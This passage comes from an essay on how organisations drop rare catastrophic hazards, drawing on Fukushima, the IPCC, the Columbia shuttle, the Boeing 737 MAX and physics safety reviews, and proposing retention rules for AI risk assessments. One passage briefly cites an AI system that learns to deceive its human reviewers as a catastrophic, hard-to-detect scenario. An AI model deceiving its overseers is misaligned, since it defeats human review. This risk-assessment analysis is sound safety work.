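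TEPCO gave the National Research Council three reasons for waiting: there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the engineers' society nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there, and the source of a great tsunami in the year 869 was still uncertain. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the government's own 2002 assessment. TEPCO had also acted on other new evidence. It raised its seawater pumps after earlier tsunami estimates and built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre after an earthquake in 2007. The National Research Council found the company's lack of urgency over the 2008 calculation puzzling.

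One explanation is that people who doubted a 15.7-metre tsunami compared the estimate with the most expensive response, a huge sea wall. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, told prosecutors that preparing for such a height had seemed unrealistic, and admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Between December 2008 and September 2009, another company took a cheaper measure at its Tokai Daini plant, waterproofing buildings for 33 million yen, then about $350,000.

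Muto, his superiors or the regulator could have ordered similar work while the study continued. Instead, on 3 March 2011, TEPCO staff asked government officials to soften the wording of a draft report on past giant tsunamis. Eight days later, a tsunami flooded the plant to a height of about 15.5 metres, and three reactor cores melted. The National Research Council says the cheaper measures might not have prevented the accident, but they might have reduced the flooding and given operators more time.

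### A sea-level range without accelerating ice loss

In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate, raising sea level by several metres. Hansen (2007) recalls that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist were seen as more authoritative, although it wasn't obvious who was right. By 2007 scientists had direct evidence that ice could speed up quickly. When Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke apart in 2002, the glaciers behind it accelerated, and satellites showed that large glaciers in Greenland were speeding up too.

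In its fourth assessment, published in 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. This range included ice flow at the speeds observed from 1993 to 2003 but left out any further acceleration, because published models could not yet calculate it. The rule resembles OpenAI's measurability criterion, since a process could enter the main figures only if someone could quantify it.

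The IPCC disclosed the omission in its summary. It said that if ice flow increased in step with temperature, the upper figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, which would take the highest to nearly 0.8. It added that larger rises were possible and declined to give an upper bound. But a planner who copied only the table would use 0.59 metres as the worst case.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that emphasizing consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers then anchor policymakers' thinking. They wanted the IPCC to explore uncertainty fully, including extremes that a consensus may exclude or play down. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.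 That objection is reasonable, because the IPCC's summary stated plainly that its range was incomplete, but the criticism that policymakers would anchor on the numbers still holds.

Michael Oppenheimer, Jessica O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes later used interviews and IPCC documents to study why the earlier consensus on West Antarctica broke down between the 2001 and 2007 assessments. In a summary reprinted in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry 2012), they attributed the change partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and divided them into groups. In 2001 the IPCC authors had agreed that a major loss of West Antarctic ice this century was very unlikely. By 2007, growing doubt about the ice sheet's stability had ended that agreement, so they gave no projection for such a loss.

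The IPCC's 2007 assessment could have included a second range that accounted for faster ice flow, and the governments that approved its summary could have asked for one. The 2021 assessment did something similar by stating, alongside its main range, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out with very high emissions. This case shows how a tail scenario can drop out of the headline figures, but because no rapid ice collapse has occurred, it does not show that the 2007 range was too low.

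### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

Foam insulation covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank. The shuttle's designers considered falling foam dangerous because the tiles protecting the spacecraft from heat were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them, so they required that the tank shed no debris. The first flight, in 1981, broke this requirement, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the spacecraft returned with an average of 143 marks per flight. As the shuttle kept landing safely, managers increasingly treated foam as a repair job rather than a danger to the crew.

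NASA's labels helped staff set aside the hazard of falling foam. Staff had to resolve an "in-flight anomaly", or prove it harmless, before the next launch. They could close one by calling it an "accepted risk", meaning a known threat that they tolerated, or "not a safety-of-flight issue", meaning no threat to the crew. After a large piece of foam came off in 1992, one office called it an accepted risk and another called it not a safety-of-flight issue. The two labels contradict each other, but both allowed the next launch to go ahead.

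In October 2002, foam broke off a space shuttle's fuel tank and struck a booster rocket. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts joining the tank to the spacecraft. NASA's photographic analysts recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly. The control board, chaired by the shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. The deadline then slipped until after the planned return of the following mission, flown by Columbia. The rules did not require reviewers to discuss open actions, so the documents for Columbia's final readiness review didn't mention the October strike.

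At the review for the flight before Columbia's, a manager argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known foam loss from a bipod ramp. This record proves little, because the formula for zero failures in the previous section still gives a 95% upper bound on the chance of a disaster of about 2.6% per flight, or one in 38. For flights that lose a large piece of bipod foam, the sample is only three, and the upper bound is 63%. Investigators later found more cases, but even with all six losses before Columbia's last flight, the upper bound is 39%.

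NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. It counted only the flights since the previous known loss, which excluded three earlier losses, and combined the left ramp with the right, where nobody had ever seen a loss. The Board counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, about 10%.

In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the shuttle's commander believed that only a thick aluminium plate beneath the tile had prevented the heat from burning through. A team counting safe landings would have recorded this flight as a success, even though the damage showed how close it came to disaster.

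Dittemore's board could have stopped flights until someone explained the October strike, but a delay would have threatened the schedule for building the International Space Station. On 16 January 2003, foam from the left bipod ramp hit Columbia's wing. Managers declined to request pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, and the spacecraft broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

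### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty reading could trigger the software repeatedly.

Aircraft makers sort possible failures by severity, and the class determines how rare a failure must be:

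| Severity class | Typical effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour | Allowed in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counteract it. Indonesia's accident investigators explained in 2019 that this classification meant Boeing did not have to analyse in detail the faults that could cause the activation, as it would have for a hazardous or catastrophic one. That analysis might have shown that the assumption about pilots was wrong.

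A small change in the assumption greatly changes the crash rate. If the activation happened as often as the major class allows, once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in 100 failed to respond correctly, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million flight hours. That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later allowed the software to move the tail about four times as far as first planned, but left the classification unchanged.

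The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, could have challenged the classification, but it had incomplete information. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international inquiry called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing didn't evaluate MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA's emergency directive again relied on pilots to follow the right procedure. By December, FAA staff had estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed another 157 people.

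*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the pilots in both 737 MAX crashes had not responded as Boeing assumed in its hazard assessment. Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the many alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. The weakness was also in the FAA's guidance, which allowed this.

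### Two alarming scenarios that physicists rejected

Experts sometimes dismiss a catastrophic scenario for good reasons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the heat from this fusion would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Teller raised this concern with colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who led the theoretical division of the American bomb project.

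The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If losses exceed gains, the reaction dies out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946, using assumptions chosen to favour ignition. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures far higher than the planned bombs could produce in a large enough volume of air. Teller and his colleagues admitted that the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

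This dismissal was much better than the ones at TEPCO or NASA because it gave a physical reason that another physicist could check and identified its weakest point. But the surviving report dates from a year after the first bomb test and stayed secret for decades, so few outsiders could examine it in time. The novelist Pearl Buck later wrote that Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, would have stopped if the risk were above three in a million. In a world of 2.3 billion people, that limit allows up to 6,900 expected deaths. The report's calculation doesn't produce a probability, so nobody could have used it to check whether the risk met Compton's limit.

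In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis, which also found that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. But bomb designers had gotten a related calculation wrong. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, raised a similar fear, that its collisions might create black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, published a safety study in 2003. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that study with newer evidence before the machine started. A separate panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then examined the argument. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report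 on LSAG Documents* lists the panel's members and the documents they reviewed.

Like NASA, CERN relied on past survival. Cosmic rays strike the Earth at energies comparable to or higher than the collider's, and CERN estimated that they had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of its entire research programmes. By itself, that count gives an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the chance that one programme would destroy the Earth. With 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, the expected loss at that bound would be about 200,000 deaths, so the Earth's survival alone was not enough to show that the collider was safe.

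Unlike NASA's managers, the physicists asked how the past cases might differ from the new one, and then looked for evidence that would hold despite the difference. They recognised that a black hole made by a natural collision might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could move slowly enough to stay. They found their evidence in dense stars, which would have trapped even the fast black holes and yet still exist.

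In August 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga challenged the case for the collider's safety, arguing that one kind of black hole might give off dangerous amounts of radiation. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who had written the analysis of stars, replied within weeks that Plaga had used inconsistent equations. Ord and colleagues' more general objection, that any such argument may contain an unnoticed error, still applies. The review also wasn't fully independent, since four of its five authors worked at CERN and the panel came from CERN's own policy committee. But because the laboratory published the argument, outsiders could challenge a particular step and get an answer.

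### What cases chosen after a disaster can show

People who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that participants who knew how a historical event had ended rated that ending as more likely than participants who didn't. Those who knew the ending were mostly unaware that it had affected their ratings.

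Japanese judges have reached opposite conclusions about Fukushima from much the same documents. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. According to Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found the government's earthquake assessment scientifically reliable and held that nuclear operators had to prevent even unlikely accidents. The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment in 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it found that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work and the tsunami was not foreseeable. Japan's Supreme Court had already finalised two executives' acquittals on criminal charges, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025).

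The tsunami alone doesn't prove that TEPCO was wrong to wait for a study. By TEPCO's own estimate, a tsunami that large would come about once in 10,000 years, so a company that waited five years had about a 1-in-2,000 chance of being hit in that time. If 2,000 companies had done the same at unconnected sites, about 1,999 would have escaped, and hardly anyone would have written about them. Waiting may still have been wrong, because the possible harm was enormous and some protection cost little. That argument depends on what TEPCO knew in 2008, and would be just as strong if no tsunami had come.

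Choosing cases by their outcome also hides how common a warning sign is when nothing goes wrong. Imagine 1,000 dismissed hazards, of which 10 later cause disasters, and suppose that engineers had objected in eight of those 10 cases. The objections look like a powerful signal, but their value depends on the other 990 cases:

| Objections among the 990 harmless cases | Disaster rate with an objection | Disaster rate without one |
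|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 of 88 (9.1%) | 2 of 912 (0.2%) |
| 792 | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

Disaster is about 41 times as likely when there is an objection in the first row, and equally likely with or without one in the second. Someone who studied only the 10 disasters couldn't tell which row was true, and would find that every dismissal had been a mistake when only 1% were.

The Columbia investigators ran into a smaller version of this problem. Five of the seven known bipod foam losses had happened on Columbia, and at first they thought NASA had missed an obvious trend. They later concluded that the pattern was probably due to the pictures available, because Columbia carried a suitable camera more often than most of the other shuttles. Judging by their figures, cameras seem to explain only part of it. Foam came off in five of Columbia's 26 photographed flights and two of the other shuttles'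 47. Chance alone would put Columbia's rate at least this far above the others' about one time in 20.

The two physics scenarios can't balance the sample, because they are famous examples of correct dismissals and nobody would be left to study either one if its dismissal had been wrong. Hazards that organisations took seriously are also easy to miss, because successful prevention leaves little to investigate. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a 13-metre tsunami, but its builders had put it on ground 14.8 metres high, and its reactors shut down safely. Because the same tsunami hit both plants, comparing them gives better evidence for the value of higher ground than studying Fukushima alone, though two plants are too few to estimate a failure rate.

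Case studies are much better at showing how a hazard gets dropped. Muto's decision, NASA's labels and Boeing's classification all date from before the disasters, so they are not products of hindsight. They show that an organisation can postpone a decision without protecting itself in the meantime, count lucky escapes as evidence of safety, or use an untested assumption to avoid the analysis that would test it. An AI developer can look for the same practices in its own assessments without knowing how often they lead to disaster.

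To estimate how often dismissals are wrong, researchers would need a list of dismissed hazards written before anyone knew the outcomes. Among these cases, NASA's file of in-flight anomalies is the closest to such a list, but it included only three of the six bipod foam losses before Columbia's last flight. Staff had missed two of the others in the pictures, and managers had recorded the sixth as an action instead of an anomaly.

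## Choosing rules that keep rare catastrophic scenarios

TEPCO, NASA and Boeing each knew of a hazard and had a rule or habit that let them stop working on it. Assessors can choose from at least seven retention rules, which keep a scenario under study, or at least on record, when another rule would remove it.

| Retention rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any scenario above a set severity if it has a written pathway | Likelihood cut-offs that ignore the size of the harm | A long list with no priorities |
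| Keep any scenario with two supporters | Votes that measure how widely known a pathway is | More worthless scenarios |
| Rank by mean or upper estimates | Medians that ignore a minority | One extreme answer can put a scenario near the top |
| Put unstudied scenarios on a watch list with owners and review dates | Scenarios that vanish or that nobody revisits | Staff time, which grows as the list does |
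| Cap the total risk dropped | Many small cuts that add up | Reliance on rough estimates |
| Reserve some testing time | Dangers left out because nobody has a test | Fewer tests of known dangers |
| Set triggers for repeating a screen | Decisions that outlast the reasons for them | Someone has to watch for the triggers |

### Severity and a written pathway

The first rule sets a level of harm, such as 100,000 deaths, and keeps every scenario that could exceed it, provided someone has written down how the harm would come about. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price defends the underlying principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is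 so harmful. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* rates a scenario in which an AI system learns to deceive its human reviewers as catastrophic in severity, "low but non-zero" in occurrence and extremely hard to detect. A severity rule would keep this scenario, whereas a likelihood cut-off could remove it and OpenAI's measurability criterion would count the difficulty of detection against it.

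However, the rule doesn't help a team decide what to study first. The 2026 expert panel gave each of the 24 categories of AI risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical efforts to reduce the risk, so a severity rule would keep all of them. The rule also fails if assessors rate the severity too low, as Boeing did with its flight software.

The pathway requirement excludes scenario C, the lone expert's hunch, because it has no steps that anyone could dispute.

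### Two supporters

Under the second rule, a scenario stays if at least two panel members support it. If 15% of the experts in a field recognise a pathway and the organisers draw a panel of n people at random, the chance that two or more of them recognise it is

P(at least 2) = 1 − 0.85ⁿ − n × 0.15 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹

For a panel of 20 this is 82%, compared with about 5 in 100 million for a 70% vote. But the result depends heavily on the size of the panel:

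| Share of the field that recognises the pathway | Panel of 8 | Panel of 20 | Panel of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 26% | 60% |
| 15% | 34% | 82% | 99% |
| 30% | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Requiring two supporters is much stricter for a small panel, because two people are 10% of a panel of 20 but 25% of a panel of 8. A panel of 8 could require only one supporter, which would raise its chance of keeping the pathway with 15% support from 34% to 73%. It could also ask outside specialists before dropping anything.

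This rule also lets worthless scenarios through. If each of 20 experts has an independent 10% chance of flagging a worthless scenario by mistake, at least two will flag it 61% of the time. With a 2% chance, that falls to 6%. Asking the supporters to write out the pathway should reduce these errors, because someone who has misread a definition will often notice when they try to fill in the steps. The written pathway also gives the other members something to check.

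### Mean and upper estimates

A retention rule can also change the order in which a team studies its scenarios. Ranking by the mean puts A first with 7,585 expected deaths, C second with 2,500, and B last with 100. A team with time for two studies would study A and C and skip B, even though C is based on a hunch.

Upper estimates give the most worried experts even more influence. If the team ranks by the single highest answer, A and C tie at 50,000 expected deaths. An upper percentile is a better choice. With 20 answers sorted from lowest to highest, the eighteenth is roughly the 90th percentile. That answer is 5% for A, because three people gave it, and zero for C. This measure separates the two scenarios without anyone reading the pathways, but only because A has exactly the three supporters it needs. If a sceptic replaced one of them, A's expected deaths would fall from 50,000 to 100.

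Another reason to use high estimates is that current AI risk models may produce only lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds may be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first, but that enforcing a risk limit may require upper bounds. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for several sources of error, including improvements in a model after its assessment and safeguards that people get around. Developers often leave this margin out.

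Here is how the main rules treat the three scenarios, assuming that B also has a written pathway:

| Rule | A (3 of 20, pathway) | B (20 of 20) | C (1 of 20, no pathway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% vote | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Rank by median | Tied first | Tied first | Last |
| Rank by mean | First | Last | Second |
| Rank by highest answer | Tied first | Last | Tied first |
| Rank by eighteenth answer | First | Second | Last |
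| Over 100,000 deaths, with a pathway | Kept | Left to other rules | On record |
| Two supporters, with a pathway | Kept | Kept | On record |

The last rule gives the most sensible result here. It doesn't determine whether to study A or B first, so the team still needs a ranking, and the mean works reasonably well for that once C is excluded. "On record" means one line giving the reason for setting C aside.

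### A watch list and a budget of 1,000 hours

A team that keeps more scenarios than it can study needs somewhere to put the rest. A watch list holds scenarios that nobody is fully analysing now, each with a named owner and a date for review. An entry for A might contain:

- the pathway, step by step
- the possible death toll and all 20 probability estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest
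- the owner and the review date
- the events that would reopen the question sooner
- any cheap protection to put in place meanwhile

The last item is there because TEPCO ordered no temporary protection while it waited for its tsunami study.

Suppose a team has 1,000 staff-hours and 40 scenarios, and a full analysis takes 100 hours. Analysing everything would take 4,000 hours. If the team studied ten scenarios and dropped the other 30, it would use its whole budget. Instead, it could fully analyse eight and spend four hours on a watch-list entry for each of the other 32:

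8 × 100 + 32 × 4 = 928 hours

The remaining 72 hours would cover one later review of every entry at two hours each, bringing the total to 992 hours. The team therefore does two fewer full analyses if it keeps the watch list.

Whether the list is worth giving up two analyses depends on which scenarios it helps the team find. Suppose the two analyses would have covered scenarios like B, where study and action prevent 10 expected deaths each, or 20 in total. Finding one scenario as serious as A's supporters believe A to be would prevent 5,000. The list would then be worth keeping if it had at least a 1-in-250 chance of leading the team to one such scenario in time.

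If entries are never removed, reviews take more time each year. A team that added 32 entries a year would have 160 after five years, and reviewing each for two hours would take 320 hours, almost a third of its budgeted hours. Owners therefore need to be allowed to close entries, provided they give a written reason.

### When to repeat a screen

If changes are equally likely at any time of year, a yearly review will discover them about six months late on average. Teams can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on events that reopen a decision, as the nuclear industry does. Under EPRI's guidance, an assessor may have to screen a plant's hazards again after a change in industry standards, a new climate projection or the annual check for new information. American regulators also required new hazard analyses at many plants after Fukushima. EPRI acknowledges that a screen describes a plant only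 at one moment, and it calls the written reasons for dropping each hazard a key output that people sometimes overlook.

For scenario A, the triggers might be a model passing a certain score on a biology test, a laboratory supplier ending its customer checks, or a similar incident at another company. Ordinary staff should be able to recognise each trigger without reassessing whether A is plausible. OpenAI's Research Categories have periodic reviews but no published triggers of this kind.

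Triggers protect only against changes that someone has foreseen, so a fixed review date is still useful. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies assess risks continuously, including before training a model and before releasing it. In an earlier survey of 51 experts that they cite, 98% agreed that the most ambitious AI companies should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one.

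### Capping the dropped risk and reserving test time

A cap on dropped risk limits the combined expected loss of all the scenarios a team leaves unstudied. The cap should cover scenarios on the watch list, because listing a scenario doesn't make it less dangerous. Suppose the cap is 1,000 deaths and the 32 unstudied scenarios have an expected loss of 40 deaths each, or 1,280 in total. The team may then leave at most 25 unstudied. Studying the other seven would take 700 hours, but the team has only 72 hours left.

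The team would have to find more staff, delay the release or ask a named manager to raise the cap in writing. The inconvenience of these options is part of the rule's value, because without the rule the team would let a staff shortage settle the matter without anyone admitting it.

The choice of estimate can decide whether the cap works. If the team uses the median, A takes up only 100 of the 1,000 expected deaths the cap allows and could be left unstudied, but A's mean alone is more than seven times the cap. Different kinds of harm are also difficult to combine, because deaths, lost privacy and damaged trust have no obvious common unit. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and often don't explain how to add them up. The cap also can't include a scenario nobody has listed, and Jackson and colleagues know of no objective test for when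 a list is complete enough.

Reserved testing time addresses dangers that a developer leaves out because it has no test for them. A developer planning 10,000 tests could set aside 1,000 for scenarios outside its main categories, choosing some at random and letting people who disagreed with the screening choose others. If the remaining 9,000 tests found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.033%, compared with 0.030% for all 10,000. Using the other 1,000 on one neglected scenario could bring its upper bound down to 0.3%, where previously there was no evidence. If the developer spread them over 20 scenarios, each would get 50 tests and a bound of about 6%, which would reveal a common failure but provide little evidence about a rare one. Reserved time doesn't help with a scenario that nobody knows how to test, unless the developer lets people use it to invent a test.

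The case for both rules, and for watch lists and the two-supporter rule, rests on arithmetic and on practice in other industries. EPRI explains how nuclear assessors record and revisit dropped hazards, but does not test whether this catches hazards they would otherwise miss. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this in AI risk assessments. There is experimental evidence on an earlier step, getting people to speak up.

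### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Managers who worry that a group agrees too easily sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, whatever that person privately believes. Experiments suggest that real disagreement usually works better.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first kind agreed with the assigned argument, knew that the second disagreed with it, and didn't know the third's view. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the three. In an earlier study, the devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

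In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. They then measured how strongly each group favoured information that supported its preferred option when searching for more. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

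A devil's advocate still seems better than no dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing choice.

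These findings suggest that a risk panel should recruit people who already take the unpopular scenarios seriously, rather than rely on sceptics to argue for them. The evidence is indirect, because the groups were small, their tasks were short and nobody was estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But it supports a low threshold for keeping a scenario open. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth said that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

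Dissenters may also fear for their careers, particularly when their managers are in the room. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help. The study put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, an AI system posted its own counterargument in the group chat every eight turns. In another, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own.

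The AI's own counterarguments made the discussion more relaxed and participants more satisfied. The private channel increased the juniors' participation but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, left them feeling less safe and less satisfied. The study measured how people felt and how much they took part, so it can't show whether either system led to better decisions. It suggests that an anonymous route for objections may not be enough to make a junior analyst comfortable defending scenario A.

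### Imagining that the failure has already happened

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member separately writes down why. Members then read out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. For an AI risk assessment, the leader might ask members to imagine that a million people have died and to write down how the model contributed. The team would then screen the answers as draft pathways.

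Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the academic evidence for premortems as thin. Collins also corrects Klein's popular claim that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiment Klein cited found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

Later studies are more useful. In one from 2010, 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its drawbacks, whether or not they also listed its advantages. This loss of confidence is helpful only if the students had been too confident in the plan.

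*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) comes closest to testing the premortem on tail scenarios. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming, and judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the hard-to-predict, potentially catastrophic problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. Gallop's thesis, which has the same title, reports that the premortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests.

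This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a single engineering case, and the judges were looking for problems that had already happened once. A later vote can also still drop whatever a premortem produces.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems in government, warn that the results may leak or that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan they dislike. They ran theirs quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. That may make people more candid, but a scenario raised in the meeting can then be lost. A company could compromise by recording the pathways without naming the people who suggested them.

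### Too many scenarios

The most practical objection to all these rules is that they would give a team more speculative scenarios than it has time to assess. At four hours each, watch-list entries for the 560 cyberattack scenarios that Murray and colleagues generated would take 2,240 hours, more than twice the budget above. The pathway requirement also filters out less than it used to, since anyone can now get fifty plausible-looking pathways from a chatbot in a morning.

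Assessors can reduce the number of scenarios by merging those that share their main steps, because a safeguard that blocks one will often block the others. They can also limit the first record of each scenario to one line. At ten minutes each, 560 of these records would take about 93 hours. Only scenarios with two supporters and a pathway that survived questioning would go on to the watch list. These steps make the problem manageable, but someone still has to read the pathways, and a tired reader will miss good ones.

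### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers object more fundamentally that ranking by expected loss could let tiny probabilities of vast harm dominate every decision. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him in happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

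An advocate could do the same to a risk panel by raising the claimed death toll faster than the panel lowers the probability. But if the panel counts only people alive today, the death toll can't exceed about eight billion. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, a scenario that killed all of them would have an expected loss of less than a millionth of a death.

That limit defeats the mugger's argument in the story, but not every argument like it. A scenario in which everyone dies has a larger expected loss than B at any probability above 1 in 80 million. The limit also disappears if the assessor counts future generations. With a trillion future lives at stake, the probability threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging of this kind without magic, using plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic probabilities that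 everyday actions could affect it.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if keeping his wallet might bring him many equally strange rewards that nobody has mentioned. The mugger's version stands out only because someone said it aloud. Ord and colleagues reasoned in the same way about dropping a pencil. Scenario C is likewise a bare assertion that a million people might die, and one could as easily assert that the time spent on C would cause a disaster by taking staff away from something else. A written pathway breaks this symmetry by giving a reason to expect one of these disasters more than the other.

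No general theory seems to escape the problem completely. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then offers more trades like it. Each trade looks sensible, because it multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is below one in a billion trillion, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

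Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast. A timid theory implies that we should refuse a slightly riskier option, however much better its payoff becomes. The third kind of theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Similar problems arise for harms, where Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, even harder to defend.

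A likelihood cut-off doesn't avoid this difficulty. An assessor who ignores everything below one in a million will treat a danger just above that line as serious and ignore one just below it, even if the second would kill a thousand times as many people. A cut-off leads to timidity, whereas expected loss leads to recklessness if the harm has no limit.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can use formal decision theory where it works and set it aside when huge values lead to absurd results. This is reasonable advice for a panel, provided that it decides in advance where the theory stops applying. Otherwise, the panel could dismiss any tail scenario by saying that the numbers are too extreme.

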